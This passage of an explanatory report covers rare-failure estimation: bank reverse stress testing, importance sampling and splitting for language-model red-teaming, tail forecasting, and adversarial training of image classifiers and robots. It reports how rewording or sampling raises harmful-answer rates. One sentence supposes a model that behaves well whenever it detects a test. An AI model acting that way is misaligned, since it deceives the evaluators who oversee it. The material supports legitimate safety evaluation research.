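In reverse stress testing, the bank starts from a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. This method is closely related to the search above. Mokinski (2017), in *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, treats finding the most severe scenario at a given plausibility as equivalent to finding the most plausible one at a given severity. If the first bank in the house-price example would fail at a loss of 6, the most plausible way for it to fail is for both prices to fall by 3.

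*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) adds a set of scenarios that are almost as plausible as the top one and would also breach the bank's capital limit. A bank that saw only the top scenario might protect itself against that one and remain exposed to the others.

In 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) required each of 110 banks to invent a geopolitical crisis that would lower its main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, as the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes. The ECB chose this target because the median fall in past bad years was around 2.25 to 2.5 points. The triggers included wars, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East.

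The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely one. It then compared the size of the economic shocks in these scenarios with historical ones. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the required amount of capital. According to the ECB, if a bank needs a shock beyond what is statistically plausible, that could mean that the bank is safe or that its models don't respond enough to bad news. Similarly, if a red team can make an AI model fail only in bizarre scenarios, the model may be robust or the team may not be very good at breaking it.

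The ECB also checked whether the banks' planned responses were feasible. Forty percent planned to sell loans or other assets, and 59% planned to suspend or cut dividends. Most of the plans looked reasonable for one bank acting alone, but selling assets would work less well if many banks tried it at once.

### How the Federal Reserve designs its scenarios

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the same severe recession for all 32 banks in its 2026 test. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58%, house prices by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, while unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%. The full scenario specifies 28 variables.

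The Federal Reserve uses "guides" to narrow the range of values it can choose for particular variables, rather than searching for each bank's worst case. It already had guides for unemployment and house prices, and in October 2025 it proposed updating them and adding guides for seven more variables, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The 2026 scenario follows the proposed guides.

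After choosing the rise in unemployment, the Federal Reserve uses a published economic model to calculate growth, income, inflation and part of the path of interest rates. This resembles filling in the unstressed factors with their expected values. In earlier years, staff used their own judgment to adjust the output of a similar model. The new approach makes the scenario easier to check, although its severity still comes largely from the guides.

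A single scenario makes the banks' results comparable but can miss dangers specific to one bank, such as the franc loans. The Federal Reserve partly compensates with extra tests. Banks with large trading operations face a separate market shock, and those with substantial trading or custody business must also survive the default of their largest counterparty.

Openness also has a drawback. Comments on the proposed 2026 scenarios were due by 1 December 2025, but the test used the banks' balance sheets from 31 December. A bank could therefore have rearranged its holdings to do better in the proposed scenario without becoming safer in other recessions. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public input on its scenarios and models every year, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). From 2028, the Fed will also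 base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its two latest tests, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), so any one scenario will have less influence.

### What a language-model red team lacks

The calculations above all need a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of factors. Banks can estimate one, however imperfectly, from decades of economic data, and developers of traffic simulators can do something similar with recorded speeds and positions. A red team for language models usually has no such distribution, because its scenarios consist of instructions, files and conversations, which have no obvious mean or standard deviation.

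A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that probability is a poor measure of how likely the situation described is. It usually falls with every sentence added, even an irrelevant one, much as extra factors distorted the bond managers' results. It also depends on how predictable the wording is, which may have little to do with how often users would create the situation.

A developer with records of real use could partly estimate how plausible a scenario is. It could describe each session by a few features, such as the tools available, the agent's permissions and the length of the task, then estimate how often they occur together. When a scenario gives an agent permission to delete a company's database, the red team could copy the other features from real sessions with that permission. This should make the scenario more plausible than adding the permission to an otherwise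 ordinary chat. The method wouldn't give a probability for the rare instruction or motive that makes the scenario dangerous.

Reverse stress testing is easier to apply to AI, since a red team can start from a catastrophe and list the conditions that would lead to it. Google DeepMind does this when it works backwards from severe harm to the capabilities a model would need. But without a probability distribution, a red team has to judge which route to the catastrophe is most plausible.

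## Language models: estimating failures too rare to observe

A red team can get exact probabilities from a language model, whereas a bank can't get them from the economy. For any prompt, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A developer can use this to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a failure, even when the failure is far too rare to turn up in ordinary tests.

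### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious method is to run the model *n* times and count the failures. If the true probability is *p*, the count will be about *np*, give or take its square root, so the typical relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure's probability with an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If the probability is 1 in a million, that takes about 100 million samples, and if it is 1 in a billion, about 100 billion. Replaying real conversations has the same limit.

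Most tests use too few runs to observe a rare failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model to avoid a security flaw in code that compares secret values. In tests of 2,000 runs each, the model typically produced no failures either before or after training, so the tests couldn't show whether the training had helped. Settling the question by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand runs.

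### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution, the proposal, under which the failure is common. Write *p(x)* for the probability that the real model gives the answer *x*, and *q(x)* for the probability of that answer under the proposal. Let *f(x)* be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure is the total probability of all failing answers:

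$$P=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q(x)* changes nothing:

$$P=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average under the proposal. A developer can therefore draw *n* answers from the proposal and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weight *w* corrects for the oversampling. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as in the real model, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing answer that the real model can.

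Suppose, as an ideal case, that the true probability of failure is 1 in a million, half of the proposal's answers are failures, and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 2 in a million, because half of it has to equal the true probability. Among 100 samples from the proposal, about 50 will be failures, give or take 5, so the estimate's error is about 10%. Sampling directly from the model would take about 100 million samples to reach the same error.

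In practice, weights vary from answer to answer. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches between the proposal and the real model build up. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and more than 10²⁰ after 500. A few very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Suppose an agent might delete a company's database either by misreading an instruction or by trying to free up disk space. Each happens once in 2 million tasks, so the total rate is 1 in a million. The proposal makes the misreading happen half the time but never produces the disk-space deletion. Each observed failure then has a weight of 1 in a million, and 100 samples give an estimate of about 1 in 2 million with an apparent error of 10%. More samples would shrink the apparent error, but the estimate would still be about half the true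 rate.

Giving the second kind of failure a small chance of being sampled may not help much. If the proposal produces it once in 10,000 samples, the estimate is again right on average over many tests. But 99% of tests with 100 samples will still miss it and give about half the true probability. The other 1% will give about 50 times the true probability, because the extra failure has a weight of 1 in 200.

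The usual warning sign doesn't catch this. Analysts often calculate the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which drops when a few samples carry most of the weight. In the example, all the observed failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is perfect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that no statistic of this kind can vouch for failures missing from the sample. Several proposals built in different ways would be a partial check, since they are less likely to miss the same thing.

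### Splitting and the cross-entropy method

Splitting avoids the single jump to a rare event by taking smaller steps. It needs a score that shows how close each sample is to failure. The analyst draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The analyst then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a sample below the score the 100 had to reach. The best tenth of the new set are rarer still. If *L₁* to *L₆* are increasingly strict levels and the last one is failure itself, then

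$$P(L_6)=P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_6\mid L_5).$$

Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a combined probability of 1 in a million. If the samples at each step were independent, 5,400 samples per step, or 32,400 in total, would give an error of about 10%. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the method needs more samples. Engineers also use the method to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic.

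A good score is hard to find because an agent either deletes the database or doesn't, and few measurements taken beforehand show how close it came to doing so. A poor score can also lead every copy towards the same kind of failure, with the same result as a proposal that misses a kind of failure.

The cross-entropy method chooses the proposal for importance sampling. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model does. Sampling from it would require already knowing the failure probability, so the method searches for the closest match within a family of proposals that are easy to sample from. It draws samples, keeps the failures, weights each by how likely it is in the real model, and picks the proposal that makes the weighted failures most probable.

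Suppose a system's stress level follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the level exceeds 4.75, which happens about 1 time in a million. The method draws samples from a proposal, which is the same curve with a different mean. No failures will turn up at first, so the method temporarily counts the top tenth of samples as failures and moves the mean to their average, about 1.8. The next two rounds move it to about 3.3 and then 4.8. By then real failures are common, and a last round settles at 4.95. With that proposal, about 540 samples give an error of 10%.

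### Experiments with fixed prompts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They took the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
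|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models would appear equally safe in a test with one answer per request, but they are 10 percentage points apart with 10,000 per request.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues built altered versions of each model that gave harmful answers more often, and used the cross-entropy method to choose among them. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the original model while using 10 to 20 times fewer. This comparison supports the method only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, at which 10,000 samples would include one failure on average. The study also reports far smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but these have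 no independent check.

Errors by the judge, the model that labels answers as harmful, also limit these estimates. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a failure with a probability of 1 in a million will appear about 100 times too common. Better sampling doesn't fix this, because the estimate still includes the wrongly flagged answers.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. In the main test, the event was a particular word appearing in an answer of up to 50 tokens. The model gives a probability at each step that this word comes next. Adding up these probabilities over ordinary answers, until the word appears, gives an accurate reference value even if the word never appears. This let them check events as rare as 1 in a billion.

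The Iterative Unalignment method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The copy then serves as the proposal distribution. When the penalty was too weak, the copy concentrated on the easiest ways to produce the event, and the estimates were far too low. To avoid this, the method adjusts the penalty during training.

On GPT-2 Small, a small model, the method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. For events below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15. Such a rough estimate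 would still usually distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion, the two rates considered earlier for failure A.

The method saved less computation for events that can happen in more ways. When three words had to appear in any order, it reduced computation by a factor of 11 at most. For common events, it is less efficient than plain sampling. For one three-word sequence that appears about once in 400 answers, it used roughly 60 times as much computation. Versions of the cross-entropy method had no measurable advantage over plain sampling on 50-token answers. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes small random changes to answers and favours those with higher scores. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

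An agent deleting a database is a very different event from a word appearing in a short text. For a failure like that, the copy needs a training signal that increases before the failure has ever occurred, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. Yang and colleagues explain that the signal should be broad, because rewarding some harmless deletions wastes samples, while ignoring one of the ways to lose the database may make the estimate much too low.

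Another approach, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model unchanged. It pauses the model partway through its answers and puts more computation into the ones that seem to be heading for failure. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each start with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look dangerous. The method might make 500 copies from those 10, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keep 500 of the other 990, each with a weight of 0.00198. The model continues all 1,000, and the process repeats. At the end, the total weight of the answers that failed is the estimated probability of failure.

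Because the total weight of each group stays the same, the estimate is right on average however badly the method guesses which answers are dangerous, though bad guesses make it noisier. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best setup was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. This setup judged partial answers by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will continue. Even the best setup's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

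A twofold gain is small compared with Iterative Unalignment's, but the samples remain useful if the developer changes the definition of failure. In one test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability of failure from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. The best version of the method reused the old samples, and its estimate of the new probability was off by about 1%. Methods that had aimed their samples at the original failure underestimated the new probability by about 60%. A red team that expects to revise its definition of harm has a good reason to accept the lower efficiency.

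Reichherzer and colleagues study whether safety training worked. They use the difference between the model before and after training to build altered versions in which the failure is common. In the example with secret codes, 1,024 samples from one altered version contained 124 failures. They then estimate the real model's failure rate either by reweighting these failures or by measuring how quickly the rate falls as the alteration gets weaker and extending that trend to the real model.

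Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from plain sampling. The method used up to about 1,000 labelled samples for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate when the failure had a single form. On longer pieces of code, where the failure had several forms and the altered versions didn't always reproduce them all, reweighting was sometimes far off. Extrapolation avoided these large errors, but it relies on the trend staying roughly straight throughout.

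### Rare answers and rare prompts

All of these experiments keep the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random choices lead to failure. In deployment, the prompts vary too. If *c* is a prompt, the overall probability is

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c).$$

A prompt that makes up 1 in 1,000 requests and produces a failure 1 time in 1,000 causes an average of one failure per million requests. So does a prompt that makes up 1 in a million requests and always produces a failure. A developer might block the second prompt once someone finds it. The first looks safe almost every time anyone tries it, but an attacker who repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

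Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a harmful request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the riskiest versions also produced harmful answers sooner in plain sampling. Even a precise estimate for one wording is thus poor evidence about the request in general.

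Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did early work on rare prompts. They estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular token when the model always chose its most probable next token. The models had only one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run about 4.3 billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and gave each estimation method the equivalent of about 65,000 runs.

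Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an actual example of the failure. In their extreme example, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pose a similar problem if the testers can't construct an input that it classifies as real use.

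Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activity of the same kind of small model. This avoids a common problem in which a search through text finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. However, the samples come from a mathematical approximation of the model's activity, so the estimate is only as accurate as the approximation.

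The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting beat the strongest alternative on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer might prefer that bias when deciding whether to release a model, but might not when dividing a budget between failures, since overestimating a catastrophe takes money from failures that happen every day.

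The usual measure of error, the squared difference from the truth, can make dangerous underestimates look small. An underestimate can be off by at most 100%, while an estimate 100 times too high is off by 9,900%. Yang and colleagues found that the event with the worst estimates, mostly far too low, showed the largest improvement on this measure. They measure error in factors of ten instead.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often rare failures occur without access to the models' inner workings. They built prompts from 40 randomly chosen tokens and used splitting, in steps of 1 in 10, to find prompts that made models generate at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves endlessly. They used answer length as a convenient score. They tested ten open models on both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on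 excessive length.

On the same set of prompts, the probability of a 20,000-token answer ranged from about 1 in 760 to 100% among the open models. It was about 1 in 76 for GPT-5.4 and 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would have found about one failure. Eshra and colleagues also report estimates from as few as 200 prompts, but in those cases at least a tenth of the prompts caused the failure, so splitting wasn't necessary.

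These figures don't measure how often users would encounter the problem. Few people type 40 random tokens, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of the original prompts with a safety filter. Changing the model that supplied the tokens sometimes changed an estimate more than fiftyfold. Eshra and colleagues reasonably present the figures as a way to compare models on a fixed set of prompts. To estimate the likelihood in deployment, a developer would also need to know how often real users send prompts like these.

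### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A developer may have 1,000 realistic test prompts but expect millions in deployment. The riskiest deployment prompt will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how much worse using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

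They first estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt leads to failure. They then transform it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk. For many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple rule. If *Q(n)* is the score that only 1 prompt in *n* exceeds, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,Q(n)+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger values of *n*. Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. Suppose the failure probability is about 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in 100 and about 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The predicted probability is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 500, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

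In one set of experiments, an AI model wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

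These are good results for a forecast that depends on ten prompts. But the largest sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, while a popular model receives billions of prompts. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and so does a new product that attracts different users.

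Angell and colleagues also used a smaller set of prompts to accurately predict the worst risk among unseen prompts. But their test was easier than deployment. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so many of the unseen prompts were probably new wordings of requests the method had already measured.

### Using the weights in training

The same correction applies when a developer trains on invented failures. Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 100,000 cases in real life but 1 in 10 in the training data. Without a correction, it counts 10,000 times too much. To restore the real proportions, each such example needs a weight of

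$$w=\frac{1/100{,}000}{1/10}=\frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

while each ordinary example needs a weight of about 1.1.

This matters most when the system can't tell the rare case from an ordinary one. For example, a warning light might signal a real emergency 1 time in 100,000. Ignoring an emergency does 10,000 units of harm, and stopping for no reason does 1. In deployment, ignoring every warning does an average of 0.1 units of harm per warning, while always stopping does about 1. In the training data, where a tenth of warnings are real, those averages are 1,000 and 0.9. Unweighted training therefore teaches the system to stop every time, which does ten times as much harm in deployment as ignoring every warning. If ignoring an emergency did 1,000,000 units of harm instead, stopping would be right in both settings.

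Overrepresenting a rare case has the same effect as treating it as more severe. A developer may want this, but should choose the amount deliberately. One way is to weight each example by its real frequency multiplied by the severity of getting it wrong. Extra rare examples are still useful with these weights because they give the system a small, steady signal instead of an occasional large one. In batches of 1,000, the emergency would appear in about one batch in 100 at the natural rate, but appears about 100 times per batch in the altered data.

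Wu and Hilton point out that adversarial training is very similar to estimating a failure's probability by importance sampling and then adjusting the model to lower the estimate. But importance sampling also weights each input by how likely it is in ordinary use relative to how likely the search is to produce it. Without those weights, a bizarre attack that the red team finds often can influence training more than a mistake that is common in ordinary use but that the red team rarely finds.

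Weights may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed a network's behaviour early in training, but that the effect faded as training continued. A likely reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. Once it does, it no longer has to trade accuracy on one example for accuracy on another, so the weights affect little except which examples it learns first. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, and with batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals, but not with dropout.

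*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022), by Ke Alexander Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, suggests that the problem comes from the standard loss function, not from the size of the network alone. The standard loss function's penalty on an example shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. When the penalty shrank more slowly, the importance weights affected the trained network again.

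Both papers mainly concern classifiers. Language models may respond more to weights because several different words can reasonably follow the same text, so a model can't fit them all perfectly, and because developers often train on each example only a few times. This is a reason for optimism but weak evidence that the correction will work. A developer who relies on weights should check the trained system on cases in their real-life proportions, including enough ordinary ones to show whether it now stops for every warning.

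## Image classifiers and robots trained on worst-case pixel changes

Much of what researchers know about adversarial training comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence. Training on such changes makes a network much harder to fool, but usually worse at recognising ordinary pictures. Robots that see through cameras have the same problem, and their mistakes can cause crashes.

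### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the version of the method that most later work builds on. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It calculates, for every colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the network's error.
2. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, and pulls back any value that has gone past a fixed limit.
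3. It repeats these two steps several times.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce its error on the altered image, keeping the original label.

A common limit is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The whole procedure tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, θ is the network's parameters and *L* is the network's error. The change δ can alter each colour value by at most ε. The attack is the maximum inside the brackets, which finds the δ that makes the error largest, and training adjusts θ to make that largest error as small as possible.

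Training on worst-case pixel changes applies the worst-case rule to a small region around each image, then averages the resulting losses over ordinary images. The bank stress tests also search for the largest loss within a fixed distance, but their distance measures how plausible a recession is, while the distance here measures roughly how visible a change is.

The search for the worst pixel change could miss it. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the runs all ended with similar errors, so a much worse change is probably hard to find by this kind of search. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

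The altered images have excellent resemblance, at least for people, who can barely tell them from the originals. Their likelihood is close to zero without an attacker, because camera noise is very unlikely to push thousands of colour values in exactly the harmful directions. Their feasibility is mixed, because the picture usually still has a right answer, but an attacker would need to alter the image file after the camera takes the picture. Attackers who can't do that have to use something physical, such as a printed patch or a spotlight.

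### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that training a classifier on images with worst-case pixel changes often makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. They also gave a simple example in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Suppose a classifier must choose between two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the right answer 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each have an average of 0.03 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is right 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training relies on the weak features.

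If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the average of the weak features points to the wrong class, and a classifier that uses it is right about 0.1% of the time. The shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature gets 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, any classifier that reaches 99% on ordinary inputs gets at most 19% under attack. More data wouldn't help, because the weak features really are informative.

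Other early work had similar results. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool.

Later theory is more encouraging. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that training a flexible enough classifier to resist changes of size ε moves the boundary between two classes by at most an amount proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how smooth the ideal boundary is. However, even a small move can cause many errors if many images lie close to the boundary.

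Adversarially trained classifiers are still substantially less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with standard classifiers. On ImageNet, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard models with the same architecture. Their average accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best standard model's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. This narrowed the gap to the best model from about 25 points to 14, although some of the narrowing may be due to better architectures. The comparison includes no adversarially trained model newer than 2024.

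Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The ImageNet models in this comparison classified an average of 46.7% of attacked images correctly. Suppose a standard model gets every attacked image wrong and all mistakes are equally bad. Giving up 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy is then worthwhile only if more than about 15% of images are attacked. If a mistake on an attacked image is 100 times as bad as one on an ordinary image, it is worthwhile even if only 1 image in 550 is attacked.

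### Natural changes, and attacks that change the answer

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training on artificial changes also prepares networks for natural ones, such as new cameras, lighting or weather. It covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar photographs too, so the study compared each model's performance with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped more consistently, but it was far from a complete solution.

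The other early assumption was that a small enough change never alters the right answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In a small study, they showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would label only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit.

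Those images aren't feasible, and a network trained on them learns wrong answers. They also make 100% the wrong benchmark for judging scores. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, and the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75% under a standard set of attacks. If people would get about 90%, that model's remaining gap is closer to 15 points than 25.

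### The robots of Lechner and colleagues

Accuracy on separate pictures can be a poor guide to how a robot behaves, because one wrong command can change what the robot sees next. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) therefore tested adversarial training on a real four-wheeled robot that follows a person.

One of the robot's two networks used camera images to classify the person's gesture as a signal to start, stop or carry on as before. The team trained three versions of this network, allowing changes of 0, 1 or 2 steps per colour value, where 0 is standard training. They ran each version through seven scenarios, including a person wearing a surgical mask and a person standing against direct sunlight, and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off. There were 2 with standard training, 2 with one-step changes and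 18 with two-step changes, even though people can't see a two-step change.

The other network turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. The team trained it with a broader method they call safety-domain training, which covers a whole set of imagined readings in which something is within 20 cm of the front of the robot, rather than small changes to real readings. The training calculates an upper limit on the network's error across the set and continues until that limit is low enough to guarantee that the robot won't drive forward.

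| Training | Obstacle readings covered | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | At least three neighbouring rays under 20 cm | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | At least one ray under 20 cm | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | As level 2, with a wider range for the other rays | 0 of 7 |

The team constructed a set of readings that made the standard network choose to drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks didn't have this weakness, but they were worse at the job.

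The two methods also caused different kinds of error. The misread gestures were scattered across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues call such errors transient. The laser networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations in which the training forbids moving forward. The team calls these errors conditional, and reserves "systematic" for a network that is wrong everywhere. Conditional errors may be easier to plan around because engineers know where to expect them. The tests covered only one robot and seven scenarios, so the exact counts mean little, but the decline at stricter settings is hard to dismiss.

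A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks. The techniques included larger networks, smoother internal functions, stronger penalties on large parameters and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which makes harmful changes to the network's own parameters during training.

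In the driving task, networks learned to steer from a human driver's recordings and then drove in a simulator built from real footage. Each network drove 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night), and leaving the road counted as a crash. Most networks with standard training never crashed in their 200 summer and winter runs. No network trained on the larger pixel changes could drive safely. The training data included no autumn or night driving, and no adversarially trained network handled these conditions. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes doesn't carry over well to natural ones.

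For the gesture task, the team collected 459 new images to estimate accuracy in real use. They measured resistance to attack on the original validation images, allowing pixel changes of up to 8 steps.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Changes up to 4 steps | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
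| Large vision transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Changes up to 8 steps, plus weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last row is an exception to the usual trade-off, since the large transformer became far more robust without losing accuracy. It was still about 5 points less accurate than the small transformer with standard training.

The third task repeated the laser experiment with networks up to 16 times as large. The extra size improved accuracy by a few points at most, while the safety training typically lowered it by around 10. In earlier trials, the physical robot had seemed to need at least 80% accuracy, and no network with a safety guarantee reached that.

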